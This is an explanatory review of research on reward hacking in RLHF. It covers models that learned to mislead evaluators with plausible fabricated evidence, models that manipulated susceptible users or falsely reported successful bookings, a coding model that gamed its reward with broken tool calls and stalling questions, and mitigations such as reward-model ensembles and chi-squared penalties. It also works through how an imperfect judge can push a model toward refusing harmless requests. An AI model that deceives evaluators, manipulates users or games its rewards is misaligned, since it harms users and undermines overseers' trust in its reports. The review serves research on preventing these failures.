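The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training. Its made-up evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical before training, but afterward it supplied plausible statistics and quotations. It also stopped contradicting itself. The original model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which gave evaluators an easy reason to reject its argument. Some of the trained model's arguments contained subtle errors about cause and effect that evaluators missed.

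The programs changed in ways that defeated the evaluators' usual checks. Evaluators often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote less of it. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on a few tests, which the programs passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

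Wen and colleagues also trained models with a correct reward, given only for right answers or for programs that passed every official test. Accuracy went up, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less than with the flawed rewards. Human approval rose only slightly or fell, so a developer who relied on it would have preferred the less accurate model. On the reading questions, this training did not improve the explanations, so people often said they were unsure about correct answers.

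Wen and colleagues also tried to detect flawed programs from their model's activations, but their classifier did little better than chance. A similar classifier had identified such programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

### A reward without the facts

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. The policy received only about the first tenth of a typical passage, which according to GPT-4o was too little to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. The policy therefore mostly had to guess, and the reward model could only score how good an argument sounded. When Chandna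 and colleagues reproduced the original set-up, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

The critics then gave both models the full passage, which required switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 because it accepts longer inputs. They also had the policy reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They say reward hacking disappeared even in this run, because they use the term only when accuracy falls as the reward rises. But in the broader sense, a model is still gaming the reward if the reward rises while accuracy barely changes.

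Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limited information was deliberate, because people with little time can't check everything either. That is a reasonable thing to simulate, but the original paper doesn't mention it and presents the training as a standard RLHF pipeline. The critique therefore greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. The results still support the narrower finding that training against a judge who can't check the facts produces answers that also fool people who lack the time to check them.

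The programming result is better supported, but still uncertain. The set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues report no corrected training run for this task, and they did not repeat the human evaluation for either task.

A small calculation shows how much depends on checking. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a fifth of its answers, right or wrong, are written convincingly. An evaluator checks some answers properly and judges those without error. The evaluator judges the rest by appearance, approving 80% of the convincing ones and 50% of the others. If the reward is the chance of approval and β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy gives these results:

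| Answers properly checked | Correct | Approved | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% → 50% | 56% → 75% | 56% → 75% |
| 20% | 50% → 88% | 55% → 75% | 45% → 58% |

Checking one answer in five is enough to make training improve accuracy if the policy has the information it needs to answer correctly. But approval ends at 75% in both rows, so we can't use it to tell a model that guesses from one that is nearly always right. The remaining errors in the second row also become harder to spot. The critics' corrected model may have changed in the same way, and only a new human evaluation would show whether it did.

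### Why more labels from the same people don't help

Majority voting can amplify errors here too. In the first reading experiment, individual evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. If every wrong answer were equally deceptive, a majority vote among five independent evaluators would lower the first figure to 33% but raise the second to 77%. Real answers vary in how deceptive they are, but voting still can't correct for the ones that fool most people.

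The corrections for label noise assume a fixed error rate below one half, but here the error rate depends on the policy, and training raises it. Even if the evaluators' mistakes about programs had been random, the original error rate of 31.3% would have required about 7 times as many labels as perfect evaluators, and the rate of 45.7% after training would have required about 135 times as many.

A common response to overoptimisation is to collect fresh labels on the trained model's outputs. This works when the reward model has misjudged text that people can judge correctly. It works much less well when people misjudge the text themselves, because each round of training can give them outputs that are harder to judge. They then need more information for each label, which can come from more time, relevant expertise, better tests or help from another model.

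### Users who reward bad advice

Paid evaluators at least try to identify correct answers, but ordinary users press thumbs-up for any reason, often before they know how the advice turned out. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model trains on such votes. They trained the model in repeated rounds using Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, the method from the false-vote experiments. In each round, the latest model talked with users, then trained on the conversations that drew the strongest approval or disapproval.

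Language models simulated the users, and the model being trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. The researchers chose four practical settings where they expected trouble.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use or theft | To encourage the urge and leave out its consequences |
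| Booking a ticket with a broken tool | Not hearing about the failure | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after doing it | To play down the risks so that the user went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's view | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

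In these runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for people seeking therapy. So the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users and a susceptible minority, whose profiles hinted that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful urges in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one demonstration, the model gave opposite advice to two users who described almost the same situation but had different character traits. The effect also appeared when the groups differed in ways other than gullibility.

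A small minority of susceptible users is enough because the formula for the best policy sets the probabilities for each prompt from the rewards for that prompt alone. If a prompt contains any clue that the user will reward a harmful answer, the best policy gives that user harmful answers, however rare such prompts are. A real network might miss a very rare clue, but 2% was common enough for this one to learn it. This suggests that paid labelling is safer in this respect, because annotators usually judge responses to other people's prompts, which contain no clues about the annotator.

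Average satisfaction scores would not reveal the problem. Suppose 70% of a service's replies get a thumbs-up, and training raises that figure to 95% among the 2% of users who are susceptible but changes nothing for anyone else. The overall rate rises to 70.5%, which looks like a small success. In the experiment with 2% of users susceptible, general benchmarks did not reveal the problem either. The trained model's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity matched the original model's, because those tests don't contain the clues that trigger the behaviour.

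### Safety data and a judge model

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, the model learned most of the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But its scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was.

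The other defence used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations in which the model behaved harmfully, regardless of how the user voted. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the harmful replies, yet the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that got through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Users may never notice this, whereas they would eventually discover that a ticket was missing.

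When the researchers gave a trained model a private scratchpad, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. This text may not reflect how the model reaches its answers, but it suggests that reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to catch this behaviour, because the reasoning can change along with the advice.

### Do real users behave like the simulated ones?

The strongest objection to these results is that the researchers told the simulated users what kind of person to be and picked settings where they expected manipulation to be rewarded. They also concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. A language model playing a susceptible user probably votes more consistently than a person would, which makes the pattern easier to learn. Williams and colleagues reply that a few real users who vote this way would be enough for a model to learn it, and that an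 experiment on real people would be expensive and ethically difficult. They also cited the human evaluations by Wen and colleagues as support. Critics have since weakened that support, including Micah Carroll, who co-led the study of simulated users. These critics distinguish between the two studies and accept that training on user feedback has led production systems to mislead people.

Data from real conversations can test part of the objection. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their values. Examples include Claude confirming that someone is the target of a conspiracy, or writing every message in a romance for a user to send word for word. Severe cases were rare. The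 most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

In a separate set of conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up votes than the baseline. This is the kind of approval assumed in the simulations. However, something other than the harmful part of a reply may have earned the vote, since these conversations were often about relationships or health, where people may be more grateful for any answer. Many users also could not have judged the harm when they voted. In about 50 cases, users had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them, and most still held those beliefs at the end of the conversation. In a similar number of cases, users sent messages the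 model had drafted and often regretted it, but they might already have given a thumbs-up by then.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. On artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the potentially more harmful one. A developer therefore can't assume that a standard reward model will counteract the users' votes.

None of this shows that training on real votes teaches a model to single out susceptible people. The closest public case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but its flattery was widespread enough for OpenAI to notice within days. Selective behaviour would be much harder to detect. The study of Claude found that potentially harmful conversations became more common over time, particularly after May 2025, but could not determine whether the models, the users or the mix of people leaving feedback had changed.

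Training on live signals from users has produced simpler forms of gaming. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports two examples from its coding model, Composer. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made, and at one point it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Asking a question is sometimes the careful thing to do, so a user could easily mistake this avoidance for diligence.

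## Which changes to the feedback or the reward reduce the damage?

Only a complete automatic check of the answer deals with noise, bias and gaming together, and many tasks have no such check. Combining several reward models, penalising unlikely responses more heavily and collecting fresh labels each reduced reward gaming in experiments that used a larger reward model in place of people. None of these three methods removes a bias that labellers share. AI labels cost far less than human labels but have errors of their own.

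| Change | Random noise | Shared bias | Reward gaming | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several reward models | Reduces its effect | No help | Reduces it, except through shared errors | Training and running extra models |
| Chi-squared penalty | No direct help | No direct help | Limits it | Less improvement if set too high |
| Fresh labels each round | Some help | No help | Reduces it | New labels every round |
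| Several raters per pair | Reduces it | No help | Little help | A multiple of the labelling bill |
| Experts or more time | Reduces it | Helps with shared ignorance | Helps where labellers couldn't check | A higher price per label |
| AI labels | Varies | Adds the AI's own | No help by itself | Human labels to check them against |
| Automatic checks | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it if the check is complete | Limited to checkable tasks |

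### Several reward models instead of one

Five reward models trained on the same labels but with different random seeds should make some different mistakes, so a response that one overrates may get a lower score from the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and taking the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, which equals the variance of the scores times a coefficient λ.

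Suppose four models score a strange response at 1 and the fifth scores it at 6, while all five score an ordinary response at 1.5. The strange response ranks higher by mean score, 2 to 1.5, but lower by minimum score, 1 to 1.5. With λ = 0.5, the disagreement penalty reduces the strange response's mean score to 0 and leaves the ordinary one's at 1.5, a wider gap than the minimum gives.

The experiment used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, small reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped (up to 70% according to the abstract). With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, while the two cautious methods did not. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to match typical disagreement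 between labellers, but if that disagreement comes from independent mistakes, the error rate is lower than 25%.

With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation on their own, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

#### Errors that the models share

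An ensemble can't remove a mistake that all its members make. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which ensembles reduced gaming but all members shared some faults. Ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward training than when the differences arose only during it.

If J judges have errors of variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

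$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

As J grows, the first term vanishes, but the variance never falls below ρσ². *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges, which made them worth only 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

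Correlation between the judges' errors matters more when a policy searches for high scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that, if the errors have light tails and any constant offset is set aside, the score of a best-of-N winner exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log N) on average. With N = 100, this limit is 3.0σ for one judge, 1.4σ for five independent judges and 2.2σ for five judges with a correlation of 0.39. In the last case, the limit returns to 3.0σ when N reaches about 8,000.

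Measuring disagreement between judges cannot detect an error they all share. If every judge overrates flattering answers by one point, their scores will be the same as if flattering answers really were one point better. Distinguishing these cases requires an outside measure of quality.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for averaging independent training runs. Gains in proxy reward carry over to the true reward when the two rewards are close on the original model's responses. Averaging can bring them closer, but not if every run learns from the same biased labels.

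Ensembles often take more computation to train or run, as *UMM-RM* (2025) notes. Giving one network several output layers reduces this. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a model with three output layers reached a similar gold reward to three separate models, after one pass of training instead of three.

### A penalty that grows faster for unlikely responses

KL divergence is lenient towards very rare responses because it is logarithmic: making a response a million times as probable counts as only 13.8. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, which uses the ratio itself:

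$$\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

Their argument assumes that the proxy has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the reference model's responses. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages there. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with it. A policy can raise the proxy through either part, but the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that it can't raise the average error by more than √χ². Therefore

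$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

In the three-response example at β = 1, the proxy gain is 0.83 standard deviations and χ² is 0.75. If r is 0.8, the true reward must rise by at least 0.39 standard deviations. The guaranteed rise falls to 0.17 if r is 0.5, and at 0.2 the bound no longer rules out a loss.

In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy could raise its average proxy reward by 100 at almost no cost in KL. Its chi-squared divergence stays at about 10,000 however rare the high-scoring responses are. (The bound itself needs rewards with a finite standard deviation, which this extreme example lacks.)

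For language models, the measured advantage of the chi-squared penalty over the KL penalty is small. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The median true reward over five runs was 16.37 for the starting model, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty. The 0.13 difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread between KL runs (0.27), although the chi-squared runs varied less (0.07). The researchers did not train on the larger model's reward because the policies could game that too.

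In tasks with many steps, the states a policy reaches matter as well as its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the original policy's actions but left patients with dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in the states the policy reached worked much better than penalising changes in its actions. This could matter for language models that act as agents, but the experiment did not include any.

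The chi-squared penalty does not make the reward more accurate. A developer needs some measure of true reward to estimate r. The bound covers only the average reward, which could rise while a few users receive harmful answers.

### Fresh labels on the current policy's responses

A developer can label the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and continue training, instead of penalising how far the policy moves. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe this practice as widespread in industry. They tested four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of labellers.

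The best approach pooled the labels from every round and restarted each policy from the supervised model. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero when the policy moved more than about 200 nats from that model, but in the fourth round it stayed above zero. Part of the improvement came from pooling, which gave the later reward models more data. But reward models trained only on the latest labels also improved substantially, which suggests that fresh labels themselves help.

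Gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Continuing from the previous round's policy was risky because a policy that had already overoptimised often failed to recover. Restarting the policy avoids this problem but discards its earlier training, and pooling the preference data means each reward model takes more compute to train.

Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier experiment with language reward models in which choosing response pairs to label by how much the models disagreed about them did no better than choosing pairs at random.

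In the four-round experiment, the gold model's judgement was by definition the true preference, so the result is weak evidence about responses that deceive labellers. Wolf and colleagues, Coste and colleagues, and Laidlaw and colleagues all report their main language-model results as gold reward, which doesn't measure whether the policies kept their general abilities.

### Better human labels

Developers often pay several people to judge the same pair, but for training, the same money buys more information if each person judges a different pair. If random slips spoil 15% of labels, a majority vote among three people reduces the error rate to 6%. By the earlier formula for noisy labels, the voted label is then worth about 1.6 ordinary labels but costs three times as much as one. Even when labellers are barely better than chance, it is worth at most 2.25 ordinary labels. Repeated judgements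 are more useful in a test set, where a developer needs to know which labels to trust, and for finding pairs on which people disagree.

Experts are worth paying much more for only when ordinary labellers tend to make the same mistakes as each other. If mistakes are random, one label from an expert with a 5% error rate is worth about 1.7 labels from someone with a 15% error rate. But in Wen and colleagues' experiment, some wrong answers misled most of the readers, and more labels from ordinary readers would not correct those errors. Extra time could help as much as expertise, although letting those readers finish each passage would have required at least five times as much labour per answer.

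An AI assistant could reduce that cost by finding the relevant lines or writing tests for a program. Its help is safest when the labeller can verify it, as with a quotation or a test that runs. Its opinion is riskier, especially if the assistant is closely related to the model being trained and misses the same errors.

Labellers could also abstain when they can't tell which response is better. Suppose they judge half of all pairs with a 5% error rate and guess on the other half. Dropping the guesses leaves half as many labels but, by the same formula, twice as much information. However, guesses that split evenly are also evidence that two responses are close in quality. A reward model trained without them gets mostly clear wins and exaggerates the gaps. An "about equal" option, separate from "I can't tell", would keep that information. These calculations assume that labellers know when they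 are guessing, but convincing wrong answers are dangerous because labellers don't realise that they can't judge them.

### AI labels

An AI model can compare responses far more cheaply than people can. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that it cost ¥0.32 to label nine responses to a prompt with GPT-3.5-turbo, and ¥6.3 to have three people compare a single pair. Nine responses make 36 pairs, so the AI labels were about 700 times cheaper per pair. The AI labels were much less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. Labelling multiple-choice and mathematics problems in several stages raised overall accuracy by 9.75% and increased the cost only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35.

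Researchers had Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters relabel up to 5,000 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH dataset. Both models reversed 52 to 54% of the human choices. A small model trained with DPO on 5,000 human labels agreed with people on 65% of test pairs, but on only 48 to 49% when trained on the AI labels. Discarding AI-labeled pairs whose label contradicted a reference model raised agreement to 57 to 60%.

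#### Does a reversed label mean an error?

A single reversal doesn't show who was wrong. The human may have slipped, or the two responses may be equally good. The overall rate tells us more. If each pair has a correct answer and the two labellers make independent errors at rates e₁ and e₂, their rate of disagreement D satisfies

$$1 - 2D = (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$$

When D is one half, the left side is zero, so at least one of the labellers must be guessing. Suppose that 25% of HH's human labels are wrong, the low end of the estimate that Im and Li cite. A perfect AI labeller would reverse only that 25%. To reverse 53%, an AI labeller would have to be wrong 56% of the time. A pattern learned from the human labels also carried over to new human judgements, so the labels can't be pure noise.

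The AI models may have rated how probable each response was as text instead of how harmless it was, since the researchers at one point describe the relabelling as a comparison of likelihoods. If so, the result is a warning about that procedure more than about AI judges in general. The test measured only ranking accuracy, so it provides no evidence about general abilities.

Agreement rates depend on which pairs researchers choose. For summaries, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) measured its AI labeller's agreement with people only on pairs where the people were highly confident. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) measured accuracy separately at four levels of human confidence. Separate figures are more informative because a disagreement with people's choice is much more likely to be an error when they were sure of it.

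*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combines a set of human labels with AI labels and defines bias as any departure from human preference probabilities. This definition counts AI labels as biased even where they are right and the human labels are wrong, so a perfect correction would also reproduce the labellers' preference for longer answers or answers that agree with them.

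### Rubrics and automatic checks

A written rubric replaces "which is better?" with narrower questions, such as whether an answer cites a source or admits uncertainty. The rubric makes the standard visible, but its writer can build in a bias, as in the social-harmony rule that rewarded avoiding corrections. A model usually grades the answers, and the policy can exploit that grader, as it did in the mathematics experiment by Ackermann and colleagues.

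A program that checks the answer has neither problem, and it is the only substitute here with good evidence that the model keeps its general abilities, from studies by Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. If its tests are incomplete, even a small gap does the most harm on the hardest problems, where a person is also least likely to notice. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts pass the tests without solving the problem. On easy problems that the model solves half the time, 98% of passing attempts are real solutions. On hard problems that it solves once in a thousand attempts, only 9% are, so training on the passing attempts would mostly teach the model to exploit the tests.

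Developers of open models already use substitutes for human labels, such as AI ratings for Tülu 3 and verifiable rewards for OLMo 3. Mixing them lets a developer use exact checks where they exist, but bias and gaming are hardest to detect in the remaining tasks, such as giving advice.

### Are prohibitions a sounder signal than preferences?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that developers should mainly learn what people reject. In Cheng's view, which answer is better depends on the user, the purpose and many interacting qualities, so no finite set of comparisons can specify it. Models then learn surface features that correlate with approval, such as agreement. Cheng says errors are discrete and can be verified one at a time. Each prohibition rules out some bad responses, and after enough of them almost anything left should be acceptable. The paper reports no experiments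 of its own, but it cites work in which training only against wrong answers matched PPO and GRPO on mathematics. It also cites Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises its answers using written principles.

The mathematics of the best policy partly supports the argument. Like the right-or-wrong rewards discussed earlier, a ban leaves the permitted responses in their original proportions, and once the policy complies, changing it further earns no more reward. But this is because there are only two possible rewards, not because they are negative. Scoring permitted answers 0 and forbidden ones −1 leads to the same best policy as scoring them 1 and 0, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Learning only from correct answers also caused little forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiment.

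Prohibitions can also be unclear or hard to verify. In PluriHarms, people disagreed widely about how harmful a request was, and their ratings could change with its wording. Wen and colleagues' evaluators often failed to spot factual errors, and asking them "what is wrong?" would not have given them more time to read. Enforcing a rule against endorsing false beliefs requires knowing which beliefs are false, as the agreement penalty does.

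Even a fairly accurate judge can push a model towards refusing. Human evaluators for *HRLAIF* estimated that GPT-4 was about 88% accurate at recognising harmful responses. Suppose such a judge wrongly flags 12% of harmless answers at random but never flags a refusal, and each flag lowers the reward by one point. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of refusing rather than giving a harmless answer by 3.3. A model that refused 10% of harmless requests would then refuse 27%. Adding more prohibitions would not correct this, because refusals don't break any.

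Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to express as prohibitions, and proposes using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and consistency while learning the rest from preferences. This narrower proposal is reasonable where someone can reliably check for violations. But the model would still learn tone and helpfulness from human preferences, so it would keep much of the incentive to flatter.
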